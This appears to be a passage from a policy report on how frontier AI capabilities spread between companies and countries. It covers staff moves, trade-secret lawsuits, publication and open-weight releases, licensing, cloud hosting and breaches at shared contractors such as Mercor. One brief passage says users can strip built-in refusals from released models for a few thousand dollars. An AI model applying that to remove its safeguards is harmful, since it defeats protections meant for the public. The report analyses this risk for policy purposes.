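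These estimates assume that people leave one at a time, and they count every departure as a possible leak even though many people keep their confidentiality promises. Colleagues often leave together, and some companies hire a whole team and license its technology in the same deal. Group departures make leaks rarer but more complete, since five people from one team can rebuild a training pipeline that none of them could alone.

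Press reports cover only a small share of staff moves between companies. Keenable's *The AI talent war* (2026), an automatically compiled list, includes 46 publicly reported moves by researchers between frontier labs from January 2025 to September 2026, 19 of them to Meta. If 5 per cent of staff left for competitors each year, a company with 4,500 employees would lose more than 200 people annually, so the list is best read as a minimum.

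The people on such lists often know the most. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* reports that Google lost Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, to OpenAI in mid-2026, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic. Researchers move partly for money, including the hope of getting shares before a company goes public. They also want computing power, a say in what gets built and the freedom to follow their own technical ideas.

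Knowledge can also spread when people leave large companies for new labs, and when people leave those labs for large companies. David Silver left Google DeepMind and Yann LeCun left Meta for new labs, according to Keenable's *Frontier AI talent movement*. Lilian Weng was the fourth co-founder to leave Thinking Machines Lab within a year, and reportedly went back to OpenAI. Keenable lists six moves from Thinking Machines to OpenAI between January and July 2026. Safe Superintelligence's chief executive left for Meta in 2025.

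### Lawsuits over departing staff

Two recent lawsuits show how hard it is to hold the new employer responsible. In the first, xAI accused OpenAI of stealing its trade secrets through engineers OpenAI had hired. A federal judge, Rita Lin, dismissed the case on 15 June 2026. She found that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced a former xAI engineer to take secrets, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026). Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* reported that xAI had already rewritten its complaint once and that the judge did not let it do so again. Her decision concerned what OpenAI knew and did, so it leaves open whether any information left xAI.

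In the second case, which is ongoing, Apple sued OpenAI, its hardware subsidiary io Products and two former Apple employees on 10 July 2026 over secrets about hardware rather than AI models. The following month it accused at least 11 more former employees of keeping or using its information, according to Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets*. Axios puts the number of former Apple employees at OpenAI at more than 400, so the accusations cover about 3 per cent of them. Apple also alleges that OpenAI used internal Apple code names to draw confidential information out of job applicants. If so, a secret can leak at an interview even if the applicant never changes jobs.

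OpenAI says it knows of no evidence that the complaint has merit, according to The Dispute Index's *Apple sues OpenAI over trade secrets taken by former employees* (2026). It has also argued that Apple didn't protect its secrets well enough, a defence that AppleInsider considers unlikely to work in *It's not our fault if you can't keep trade secrets* (2026). This argument concerns the second condition in the definition of a trade secret, that the owner made reasonable efforts to keep it secret. A company that shares its methods freely among its staff may also weaken its legal claim to them.

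In October OpenAI agreed not to use the disputed Apple trade secrets and to make forensic copies of 14 employees' devices, as reported by Levytam (2026), in *OpenAI Agrees Not to Use Allegedly Stolen Apple Trade Secrets [Report]*. The same month OpenAI accused a former employee of taking files about an unreleased AI product to Apple, and asked the judge for time to investigate and perhaps file counterclaims, according to Law360's *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Worker Took Confidential Files To Apple*. Apple and OpenAI were still gathering evidence in late October.

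Trade secret cases against departing employees mostly concern copied material. According to *Protecting Trade Secrets in the AI Sector*, by Counihan, Damm and Solowiejczyk, the usual allegations are that an employee took model secrets in the last days of a job, hid it, and went straight to a competitor. The prosecution of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, also rested on copied files. A researcher who takes secrets only in memory is unlikely to end up in court, so the number of lawsuits is a poor measure of how much leaks when staff change employers.

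### How the number of firms matters

Within a single company, a researcher who changes teams takes nothing outside. Split the company in two, and some of the same moves become moves to a competitor. To see how many, let each firm's share of the industry's researchers be s₁, s₂ and so on, and suppose that people leave firms, and land at firms, in proportion to these shares. The chance that a move starts and ends at the first firm is s₁ × s₁. Adding up these chances for all firms gives the share of moves that stay inside a company, so the share that crosses a company boundary is

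crossing share = 1 − (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

With n firms of equal size, this becomes 1 − 1/n, which is 50 per cent for two firms, 80 per cent for five and 95 per cent for twenty. Most of the increase comes with the first few firms, since going from one firm to five adds 80 percentage points and going from five to twenty adds only 15.

A smaller share of moves cross between firms when the firms are unequal in size. If one firm employs 80 per cent of researchers and four others employ 5 per cent each, only 35 per cent of moves are between firms. Nobody publishes good counts of researchers at the leading American developers, but computing power can serve as a proxy. Epoch AI's estimates of computing power at the five largest developers give a share of 78 per cent, almost the same as for five equal firms. If the largest split into ten equal parts, the share would rise to only 85 per cent. If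 the two largest merged, it would fall to 63 per cent.

A move can leak a particular secret only if the person moving knows it. If only one of n equal firms has the secret, the share of all moves that take someone from that firm to a competitor is 1/n × (1 − 1/n). That is 25 per cent for two firms, 16 per cent for five and just under 5 per cent for twenty. With more firms, each person who knows the secret is more likely to end up at a competitor, but fewer people know it. This favours small companies, but only if few of them hold the same secrets. If all twenty firms hold the secret, an outsider can recruit from any of them.

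The formula also treats the number of moves as fixed, although more employers competing for the same people will probably raise it. Suppose that going from two firms to five raises the share of researchers who move each year from 10 to 15 per cent. The crossing share also rises, from 50 to 80 per cent, so the share of researchers who join a competitor each year goes from 5 to 12 per cent. If only 10 per cent still moved each year, that share would rise from 5 to 8 per cent, so a little under half of the increase would happen without the extra moves.

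Spin-offs are missing from the model because a firm that doesn't exist yet has a share of zero and so receives no staff. In reality, founders may bring the capability to a spin-off on its first day. Marx, Strumsky and Fleming (2009) cite research suggesting that more new firms form in states that ban non-competes, though they consider the causal evidence thin.

SignalFire found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse, and for Google DeepMind the ratio was almost eleven to one. If people moved in proportion to company size, as many would move in each direction. Lopsided flows concentrate knowledge in the company that attracts the most staff. That company holds many firms' secrets, which makes it a better target for anyone trying to steal them or recruit people who know them.

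Moves abroad matter most for containment, but the formula counts them the same as domestic moves. When a researcher moves between Californian companies, the secret stays under the same courts and export rules, whereas a researcher who joins a company in a rival country takes it beyond their practical reach. It is unclear whether having more domestic companies makes moves abroad more likely. It gives foreign recruiters more people to approach, but it also gives unhappy researchers more places to go without leaving the country. Strict non-competes can encourage moves abroad, because someone barred from working for any domestic competitor has more reason to look overseas.

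### How mobility can lengthen a lead

Free movement of staff also helps companies invent things, and a country whose companies invent faster may stay further ahead. Gilson argues that each employer wants to keep its own staff while learning from other companies' staff. If all employers keep their staff, none of them learns from the others. California's law prevents this by taking away employers' choice of whether to restrict staff from moving.

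Evidence from Michigan supports this. *Regional Technological Dynamism and Noncompete Clauses* (2016) found that after the repeal, the state's technical workers became more likely to switch to another industry, where they earned less, presumably because their skills were less useful there. Fewer workers moved into new types of jobs.

Fallick and colleagues built a small model of the trade-off. Each of g firms produces a design whose quality is a random number between 0 and some maximum, and the firm with the best design then hires everyone else's workers. The expected quality of the best design is g/(g + 1) of the maximum, so each extra firm improves it, but by less than the one before. A worker has a 1 − 1/g chance of having to change employer, the same as the crossing share for equal firms. The prospect of such moves leads firms and workers to invest less in training, because some of the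 benefit would go to a later employer.

Which effect is larger depends on β, the share of the value produced in the new job that goes to the worker. An extra firm raises output if β exceeds (g − 1)/(3g − 1). This threshold is 0.2 for two firms, 0.29 for five and never more than a third. The table shows the results when workers get half.

| Equal firms | Moves that cross a boundary | Expected best design (maximum = 100) | Output from skills (one firm = 100) |
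|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 50 | 100 |
| 2 | 50% | 67 | 133 |
| 5 | 80% | 83 | 167 |
| 20 | 95% | 95 | 190 |

In this model, the first few extra firms bring most of the benefits and most of the leaks. But the model gives every firm the same chance of a brilliant design regardless of size, which fits makers of computer parts better than AI developers. A lab with a twentieth of the computing power can't test ideas at the largest scale, so the gain from splitting up a big AI company is probably smaller than in the table, and could be negative.

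Faster innovation can lengthen containment because domestic developers reach each capability earlier. Suppose foreign developers are 8 points behind on the Epoch Capabilities Index and improve by 14 points a year, so they need about seven months to reach today's domestic frontier. If free movement of staff at home raises the domestic pace from 14 to 16 points a year, the gap grows to 12 points in two years, and catching up then takes about ten months. Containment time is three months longer, but foreign developers reach any given level on the same date as before, so the extra months help only if defenders use them.

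The argument also depends on the gains staying in the country. If foreign developers also speed up by 2 points a year, the gap remains at 8 points and they reach every dangerous capability sooner. Researchers who move abroad could cause this, but one domestic company that learns a technique from a new hire and publishes it would be enough.

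## Leaks through publication and downloadable models

Publishing a secret in a paper reveals it to every competitor at once, at home and abroad, while a researcher who changes jobs takes it to only one. Publication also doesn't require anyone to breach confidentiality. A company can prevent this kind of leak by choosing not to publish, but it has no such control over theft or resignations. Most AI companies still publish some of their work because they benefit from doing so.

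### Why companies give knowledge away

One reason companies publish is to recruit researchers. Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, argued that researchers prefer employers who let them publish, partly because papers show their skill to other employers. The most talented young researchers have the most to gain, so a secretive company has more trouble hiring them. Papers also bring the company prestige and let its managers compare in-house work with research elsewhere.

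A company can also profit from giving away an idea if the idea makes something it owns more valuable. Bostrom's example is a mining company that invents a way to reach difficult ore. Other mines may copy the method, but the inventor's own deposits are still worth more. Similarly, a cloud company can profit from giving away a model because users need computers to run it. In July 2024, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, gave a related reason for releasing models. He wrote that selling access to models wasn't Meta's business, so releasing them didn't cut into its revenue.

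A free model can also take customers from a rival's paid one. A developer in fifth place may earn little from its model, but if it releases the weights, the leader has to cut its prices or show that its own model is worth the higher price. If programmers then build their tools around the free model, it can become a standard, which helps its developer sell later products to them.

### What each kind of release reveals

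| Release | What outsiders learn | Who gains most |
|---|---|---|
| Product demonstration | That the capability exists, and roughly how good it is | Rivals that already have the chips, data and staff to build it |
| Technical report without methods | Test scores, weaknesses, sometimes the model's size | Rivals deciding what to work on next |
| Paper with methods | The idea, and often the settings that worked | Capable teams that would not have had the idea |
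| Training code | How to run a large training job efficiently | Teams with less engineering experience |
| Weights | The capability itself, but little about how the developer achieved it | Anyone who can run a model but can't afford to train one |

The last three rows follow *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020), which argues that publication most helps attackers who are skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to have discovered it. The paper calls this range of skill the "Goldilocks zone".

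The formula for containment time, T = min(D, L + U), gives a rough estimate of this effect. If a company publishes at once, L is zero, so publication saves an outsider D − U months, or nothing if U is larger than D. A leading rival that would have found a technique in eight months (D) and needs four to apply it (U) saves four months. A mid-sized company that would have taken thirty months and needs six saves twenty-four. A criminal who can't pay for a training run saves no time when a technique is published, but he could run downloaded weights within a couple of weeks.

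A developer cannot recall a model's weights after publishing them. A company that only sells access to a model can close a suspicious account, add a filter or withdraw the model when it discovers a danger. Published weights are copied to machines the developer doesn't know about, and those copies remain in use even if the developer releases a safer version. Built-in refusals offer little protection because users can remove them. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) puts the cost of stripping the safeguards from one leading open-weight model at a few thousand dollars in computing.

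### How models like GPT-3 spread

OpenAI described its language model GPT-3 in a paper in May 2020 but kept the weights private and sold access to the model. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Ben Cottier's 2022 set of case studies for Rethink Priorities, traced how other developers caught up.

| Date | Event | Months since the paper |
|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | DeepMind has a better model, Gopher, which it announces a year later | 7 |
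| May 2022 | Meta releases OPT-175B, a deliberate copy, to researchers it approves | 23 |
| August 2022 | Tsinghua University and the Chinese company Zhipu announce GLM-130B, probably better than GPT-3 | About 26 |

In mid-November 2022, two and a half years after the GPT-3 paper, Cottier was 90 per cent confident that the public still couldn't freely download any model clearly better than GPT-3.

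Computing power held the followers back most, and expertise came second. Cottier estimates that OpenAI spent about $49 million on computing for GPT-3, including failed attempts, and that Meta spent about $6 million on its copy two years later, using better chips. A team with around $10 million for computing would have needed only about four people with the right experience. With $2 million, it would have needed talent and hardware that only the top three to seven labs had. Data was cheap by comparison, and most of the algorithmic insights were public.

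Google and DeepMind already had the chips and engineers to build a model like GPT-3. In *Drivers of large language model diffusion*, Cottier (2022) argues that they did not know such a model would be so useful, or that making it larger would bring predictable gains. For them, the leak was the news that GPT-3 had succeeded, which Cottier guesses sped up their work by six months, with a range of one to eighteen months. Much of the excitement came after the paper, when people with access to GPT-3 posted examples of what it could do on Twitter. Withholding the paper while selling the product might therefore have delayed the leading rivals only a little.

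Smaller teams gained more from published details. The research collective EleutherAI copied GPT-3's published training settings, which Rethink Priorities estimates saved it a month. The lack of public training code delayed EleutherAI by about two months but delayed Meta, which had more engineers, by only two weeks. The chipmaker Nvidia's free Megatron-LM code, which Meta used, later filled much of that gap. Cottier calls this process a diffusion cascade, in which each published tool, dataset or smaller model supplies one missing part until outsiders can reproduce a model that its developer never released.

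These estimates come from one researcher, Cottier, who says many of them could be wrong by a wide margin. The order of the obstacles is more reliable than the number of months.

It took at least two and a half years for an open-weight model clearly better than GPT-3 to appear. But only 111 days after Claude Mythos Preview launched, there was an open-weight model that could break into the same simulated network as Mythos Preview, though less reliably. In 2022 hardly anyone who could afford to train a model like GPT-3 was willing to give it away, whereas several well-funded companies now routinely release theirs. Everyone also knows now that larger models work better, so there is no longer any value in keeping that secret. There is still value in keeping news of a specific capability secret, as with the recently disclosed cryptographic weaknesses.

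### The retreat from publication in the United States

OpenAI first held back a language model for safety reasons in February 2019, when it delayed releasing the full weights of GPT-2 because people might use the model to mass-produce fake news. Two master's students at Brown University soon built and published their own version to show that the delay was futile. OpenAI published its methods for GPT-3 but kept the weights. In its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4, it also withheld the model's size, training data and training method, citing both competition and safety.

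In late 2022, Cottier estimated a 70 per cent chance that Google, DeepMind and OpenAI would become more closed. By 2025, Google DeepMind had followed OpenAI in doing so. Seven current and former staff told the *Financial Times* that the company had made it harder to publish research in order to protect its lead, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). DeepMind now delayed publishing "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and one researcher said, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now," as quoted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). The company replied that the rules spare researchers wasted effort and that it still publishes hundreds of papers a year, according to joshuaberkowitz.us' *Shifting Tides*. Both accounts can be true, since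 a lab can publish hundreds of papers while holding back the few that rivals most want.

Delaying publication by six months can matter a lot when leads are this short. A rival might need eight months to find a technique by itself, but only three to apply a published one. If the paper appears immediately, the rival has the technique in month three. If it appears six months late, it doesn't help the rival, because applying it would take until month nine and the rival would find the technique alone in month eight. A slower follower would still benefit from the delayed paper, but six months later than it otherwise would.

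Meta has grown more cautious too. In July 2025, a year after arguing for open release, Zuckerberg wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it open-sourced. The next step would be to keep whole models inside the company. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reports that more than two dozen sources described debates about this at the two companies. Some staff want to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and others question whether to train them at all, according to Parekh's (2026) summary in *AI*. Keeping a model inside would end leaks through its answers and its weights. But the staff would still know how they built it, and a rival gains more by hiring them when the company publishes less.

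### Chinese weights in American products

Chinese developers, by contrast, have released models for download. They compete abroad against better-known American products, and a customer who distrusts a Chinese service may accept a Chinese model that runs on a server in the United States. The Chinese state also encourages these releases. The House Homeland Security Committee cites a directive from China's State Council to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and reports that state funds and subsidised computing help developers bear heavy losses.

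This openness has limits. In September 2025, Alibaba offered its large Qwen3-Max model only through its own services, but kept releasing the weights of smaller Qwen models. According to the committee, some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced models. It has since drafted export controls on some AI technologies. As Chinese models improve, their developers have more to lose by releasing their weights.

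The committee's report, which it published with the House Select Committee on China on 20 November 2026, examined why American companies adopt these models. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, sums up the reasons as low cost, easy customisation and good performance. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) gives details of the three companies that the committees investigated:

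- Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States. They help with about 80,000 exchanges a day between the company and its guests and hosts.
- DoorDash has deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. It would need about six months to replace one of them, but could drop most of the others almost immediately.
- Anysphere built its Composer 2 coding model on a base model from Moonshot AI. The public learned this only when an independent developer recognised the base model.

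These cases show how quickly a developer loses track of its weights, although no American secret is leaking, since the technology is moving to the United States. Airbnb and DoorDash had paid the Chinese developers nothing and had no contract with them, so the developers have no sales records of who uses the models. An American company that released a dangerous model by mistake would have the same trouble finding the copies.

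The chairs, both Republicans, compare the models to Huawei equipment, which Congress later had to pay telephone companies to remove. The comparison is weaker than it looks because Beijing can't switch off a downloaded model, which keeps working even if its developer changes the terms. DoorDash's estimates also suggest most uses are easy to replace. Dependence is more plausible for customers who need each new version. Chinese experts quoted in Global Times' *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026) called the investigation politically driven and warned that it would raise costs for American companies and consumers.

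In September 2026 an American frontier developer reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had launched five months earlier. In July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 had failed all 41 exploit tasks. If the developer is right, requiring a model to build complete exploits, a stricter standard for hacking capability, gave defenders about two more months. A four-month lag offers little protection if the older model is already dangerous, and CNAS (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, argues that governments should judge Chinese systems by what they can do and not only by how far they trail.

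### Small firms and challengers

If small companies published more than large ones, splitting up a big developer would increase leaks through publication. The best count so far gives no sign that they do. 许 (2026), in *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* ("More than half of AI start-ups have never published a research paper"), reports that John Ioannidis of Stanford University and colleagues searched for papers by all 317 private AI companies that had been worth more than $1 billion at some time between 1998 and 2025. They counted only papers with a company researcher as first or corresponding author. The top 5 per cent of companies received more than 90 per cent of the citations, and OpenAI alone received nearly 40 per cent. Yet only eight of OpenAI's roughly 4,500 employees had published five or more such papers.

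The count omits blog posts, technical reports and released weights, which many young companies now use to publish their work. It also leaves out Google and Meta, which are public companies, and every start-up worth less than $1 billion. It is therefore weak evidence of what a company formed by breaking up a frontier developer would do.

Market position explains which companies have recently released model weights better than size does. In 2025 and 2026 the leaders, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, did not release the weights of their best models. The gpt-oss models, whose weights OpenAI released in August 2025, were weaker than its paid ones. Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Zhipu are smaller and behind, and they release the weights of strong models. That comparison alone can't separate size from position, but Meta and Alibaba are huge companies that trailed the leaders in 2025, and they released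 weights too. Safe Superintelligence is tiny, but it announced at its founding that it would sell nothing before it had built a safe superintelligence, so it has no use for the free advertising that releasing weights provides. These are only a handful of cases, and several of the trailing companies are Chinese, so national policy may account for part of the pattern.

More companies usually means more developers trailing the frontier. If each trailing developer had a 20 per cent chance per year of releasing weights close to the frontier, and each decided independently, five of them would have a 67 per cent chance of producing at least one release within the year. A single release is enough to make the weights available to everyone. Each developer can also justify a release by saying that someone else will publish soon anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe advise researchers to set that excuse aside and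 ask which decision they would want the whole field to make.

Publication also affects how many developers there are. Bostrom reasons that if every company had to make all the discoveries itself, a team twice as large would have more than twice the chance of winning. When everyone can build on shared ideas, size matters less and small teams can compete. The retreat from publication should therefore favour a few large companies, leaving fewer teams that could hold the next secret. But high computing costs also favour large companies, so it would be hard to tell how much of any future concentration came from secrecy.

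### When publication helps defenders

Computer security researchers have long published the flaws they find, and AI researchers borrowed their arguments for doing so during the dispute over GPT-2. Shevlane and Dafoe explain why those arguments work for software. Attackers would probably find the flaw anyway, a programmer can often write a fix within weeks, and automatic updates deliver it to millions of machines. In other fields, the fix is slow or impossible. When a researcher showed in 2003 how to derive a building's master key from an ordinary one, he had no simple remedy to offer except replacing the system. Similarly, publishing a uranium centrifuge design doesn't help anyone build better shelters against a nuclear attack.

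Shevlane and Dafoe think much AI misuse is closer to the master-key example because it is hard to fix. Criminals had already faked a chief executive's voice over the telephone, and no software update can stop people from trusting a familiar voice. Detectors offer limited protection, because an attacker can test fake text against the detector and send only what passes. They tentatively conclude that publication harms security more than it helps in a significant fraction of AI cases. They do not weigh the wider benefits of open science, which might still outweigh the harm.

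By these criteria, a single software flaw found by an AI model is a good candidate for publication once the software's owner has had time to repair it, but a model that finds thousands of flaws is not, because owners can't repair them all before attackers use some. The cryptographic weaknesses are also digital, but replacing the affected systems takes years, which supports the decision to withhold the methods.

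Secrecy also creates safety risks. Bostrom argues that people fool themselves more easily about their system's safety than about its abilities, because abilities get tested more often. Outsiders can correct that bias, and they may care more about safety than a company's own staff do. Ioannidis similarly argues that nobody can check a company's scientific claims if it never publishes the evidence. Released weights let researchers look inside a model, alter it and repeat each other's experiments without asking permission.

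Bostrom worries mainly that openness brings competitors closer together. A developer that needs six more months to make a finished system safe can't take that time without falling behind if its lead is only four months. This example is realistic, since measured leads today are four to ten months. He therefore favours openness about safety techniques and a company's goals, but not necessarily about its algorithms or code. He also notes that a lab could publish freely early on and stop later, although nobody could then rely on its promise to share.

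Much safety research doesn't need the newest weights. An older open model is enough for many experiments, and outside testers can study a closed model under supervision. Supervised testing works only if the testers may report what they find. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) describes Reuters reporting that Anthropic and OpenAI have sought considerable control over these reports out of concern for trade secrets. A company could protect its methods by checking a report for technical secrets while leaving the evaluator free to publish every safety finding. If the company can also veto the findings, outsiders have a much stronger case for demanding the weights.

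## Leaks through licences, hosting and shared suppliers

A company that publishes nothing may still have to share its secrets with business partners, and secrets are hard to sell. The economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out in a 1962 essay on the economics of invention that a buyer can't judge what an idea is worth without knowing what it is, but once the seller has explained it, the buyer already has it and has less reason to pay.

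Suppose a small lab has found a training method that would save a larger developer $10 million in computing costs. The developer has heard many such promises and thinks this one has a 30 per cent chance of being true, so it will pay at most $3 million for the method unseen. The lab knows the method works and wants at least $5 million, so they make no deal, even though a sale would have benefited both. If the lab explains the method to prove that it works, the developer can try it without paying.

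A licence can get round this problem in several ways. The buyer can sign a confidentiality agreement before the seller explains anything, though large companies often refuse because their own researchers may already be working on the same idea. The seller can also show results and hold back the method. If the lab trains a small test model that raises the developer's confidence to 90 per cent, the developer will pay up to $9 million. But the developer also learns from the test that the saving is possible, and the GPT-3 case suggests that knowing this can save a strong rival months. Payment can also depend on results, so that the seller earns little if the method fails. Patents do not help, because the patent office publishes them.

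Most AI developers avoid the problem by selling a model's outputs. A customer can test the model for a few dollars without seeing its weights, but some customers break the developer's terms by training their own models on the outputs.

### What partners can see

Some partners get much more than outputs. The table describes typical arrangements, since most of the actual contracts are confidential.

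| Arrangement | What crosses the company boundary | What the contract usually limits | How a leak might come to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology licence | Weights, code, sometimes research methods | Purpose, duration and passing the material on | An audit, or a close resemblance between the two companies' later models |
| Cloud hosting | Weights, the code that runs them, prompts and outputs | Access by the host's staff, and any use except running the model | The host's own logs, which the developer may never see |
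| Licence and hiring in one deal | Code, sometimes weights, and the team's insights and tacit knowledge | Which technology the buyer may use and which staff may move | A complaint from a third party whose secrets the team also knew |
| Data or testing contractor | Insights into training tasks and marking, outputs of unreleased models | Storage, and reuse for other customers | A thief's offer to sell the data, or a rival's model that knows the tasks |

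### Microsoft's licence from OpenAI

Microsoft has backed OpenAI since 2019 and owns about 27 per cent of it. Under terms announced in October 2025, Microsoft has rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032 (Microsoft, 2025). Its rights to research, meaning the unpublished techniques OpenAI uses to build its models, last through 2030 or until an expert panel confirms that OpenAI has built artificial general intelligence (AGI), whichever comes first. AGI roughly means AI as capable as people across most kinds of work.

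Research in this sense includes models that OpenAI keeps for internal use. It doesn't include network designs, weights, or the code for running and fine-tuning models, but Microsoft has separate rights to those. Both weights and insights can therefore reach Microsoft, in some cases before OpenAI has released a product. In the formula for containment time, T = min(D, L + U), L is then close to zero for Microsoft. However, having these rights doesn't mean Microsoft has used them, and the announcement doesn't reveal which files or methods it has received.

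The same agreement allowed Microsoft to pursue AGI alone or with other companies, so OpenAI's licensee could also be its competitor. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to do so before anyone declared AGI, its models would be subject to compute thresholds. Those thresholds were well above the size of the systems used to train the leading models of the time, so they did little to restrict Microsoft in the short run.

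In April 2026 the two companies changed the terms again. According to Microsoft (2026), its licence to OpenAI's models and products still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI can sell its products through any cloud company. PPC Land's *Microsoft and OpenAI rewrite the deal* points out that OpenAI can now grant comparable rights to others. More companies could therefore hold frontier models without learning to train one. The April announcement doesn't mention research methods, so it is unclear whether Microsoft's rights to them still end in 2030, or earlier if the panel confirms AGI.

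OpenAI would have trouble noticing a leak from inside Microsoft because engineers there can legitimately use OpenAI's licensed material. OpenAI also has no employment contracts with those engineers, so it depends on Microsoft to hold them to their promises when they leave. Nothing suggests that the president of Microsoft's AI platform took an OpenAI secret to Anthropic, but a licence means that people who leave the licensee could take the licensor's secrets with them.

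### Weights on another company's computers

A developer that rents computing power has to put its model's weights on machines that another company controls. It can encrypt the weights in storage and in transit, but the chips have to use them in decrypted form. Some newer chips do this in a protected area that the host's administrators can't read, and the developer's system releases the key only after verifying that the machine is running approved software. But someone who can tamper with the hardware may still be able to steal the weights.

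How much the host learns depends on who runs the model. If the developer rents bare machines, the host can see how many chips a job uses and for how long, which reveals the rough size of a training run. If the cloud company sells the model to its own customers, prompts and answers may also pass through its systems. Stolen weights can give a thief the model's abilities and, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note, reveal some of the algorithmic innovations behind it.

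Two recent incidents at hosting companies exposed customers' data rather than a frontier developer's weights. Hackers stole internal credentials from Fireworks AI, a start-up that helps programmers use open models, and used them to enter Uber's account. According to Bureau of AI's *Hackers stole data on thousands of Uber drivers* (2026), notices in three states reported that at least 7,870 people were affected. The breach also exposed data from customers of the software company Notion, including transcripts of AI chats. Fireworks blamed a group that steals access to AI models to use or sell it.

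In the other incident, attackers stole prompts from three hosting companies for months before researchers caught them, according to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026). OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to many hosts, responded by removing 125 connections from its list of connections that qualify as storing no data.

A theft of weights or methods could easily stay hidden for longer. Uber notified state officials because the stolen data included personal information, which a training method doesn't contain. Copying the weights might show up in the host's records as an unusually large transfer, but the developer would find out only if the host looked for it and told them. When leads last four to ten months, noticing a theft a few months late can use up most of the time a developer has to respond.

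### Licensing a start-up and hiring its team

Arrow's problem is hardest to solve for tacit knowledge, because the seller can't write it down even for a buyer who has paid. Several large companies have dealt with this by licensing a start-up's technology and hiring the people who built it. In March 2024 Microsoft reportedly paid about $650 million to license the start-up Inflection's models and hire most of its staff. Google made similar deals with the chatbot company Character.AI in August 2024 and the coding start-up Windsurf in July 2025.

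For the start-up this is a sale, and its consent removes the legal risk the buyer would take by hiring the same engineers without a licence. The deal can still leak other people's secrets, because the team may know things that belong to customers, partners or earlier employers. The start-up has no right to sell those secrets, and the new employer can't easily separate them from the knowledge it has paid for.

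An existing licence can also hinder a new deal. OpenAI had tried to buy Windsurf before Google made its own deal with the company. The purchase reportedly failed partly because OpenAI did not want Microsoft to gain rights to Windsurf's technology under their agreement.

These deals move knowledge from small companies to large ones, but the start-up usually keeps its own copy of the technology, so both companies then have it. The knowledge can also soon spread from the buyer to other companies when staff leave. Noam Shazeer, who co-invented the transformer, left Google in 2021 to found Character.AI, returned to Google under the 2024 deal and went to OpenAI in 2026.

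### Contractors who work for several developers

AI developers pay outside firms to recruit doctors, lawyers, programmers and other experts, who write training tasks and mark models' answers. Each leading lab spends roughly $1 billion a year on this data, according to *Foreign influence risks in the AI data annotation sector* (Hovde, 2025). The data firms seldom need the weights or the training code, but they learn which skills a developer is working on and what the developer counts as a good answer.

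This is a problem if one customer takes control of the firm. In June 2025 Meta bought 49 per cent of Scale AI, then one of the largest data firms, and hired its chief executive. *The Human Data Supply Chain Behind Frontier AI* cites a Reuters report that Google planned to leave Scale afterwards because rival labs feared that strategic and technical information would leak. Hovde warns that foreign investment in American data firms could give competitors abroad similar access.

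AI companies can also share testing vendors. Ofonagoro (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* that incidents at the three companies in 2026 involved the same vendor.

### The Mercor breach

The best-documented breach at a shared contractor began in March 2026, when a hacking group called TeamPCP planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a free library that programmers use to connect their applications to AI services. Programmers typically download it millions of times a day. The code collected passwords and access keys from the computers it reached, according to *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026). The code was removed within hours of its discovery, but by then it had affected thousands of companies.

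One of these was Mercor, a three-year-old company that supplies expert-written training data to OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and others. On 30 March another group, Lapsus$, said it had taken four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code and database records. It published samples that appeared to include internal chat messages, support tickets and two videos of contractors talking with Mercor's AI systems. Mercor confirmed that it had been breached and that the breach was linked to LiteLLM, but did not answer Nolan's questions about Lapsus$. It is unclear how Lapsus$ got the data, although security researchers believe TeamPCP had begun working with the group.

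Mercor's customers had to assume that some of their secrets were in the stolen files. Meta suspended its work with the company, and OpenAI and Anthropic started investigations, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). Mercor's contractors filed at least seven class-action lawsuits over the exposure of personal data, which allegedly included screenshots of their computers, according to Bindley's *USA: AI startup Mercor sued over hiring practices* (2026). If those screenshots showed the contractors' work, they may also have shown the tasks that AI developers had ordered.

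The thieves faced Arrow's problem too. They had to publish samples to prove they had anything to sell, and a buyer still couldn't check the rest. Kannegieter, in *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race*, gives the alleged asking price as $1 million for a non-exclusive copy, when Mercor was paying its contractors more than $1.5 million a day. Kannegieter considers this a bargain if the files cover a substantial share of Mercor's projects. But the low price could also mean that the files were worth little, or that buyers didn't trust the sellers.

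Nobody outside the investigations knows how much training data or inside information about the developers' methods the thieves took, so the case isn't a proven leak of an AI capability. It does show that a single attack can put several frontier developers' secrets at risk without touching their own systems. The customers learned of the danger quickly because Lapsus$ wanted money and advertised the theft. A foreign intelligence service would have kept quiet. Kannegieter speculates that more sophisticated hackers may also have been after the same data.

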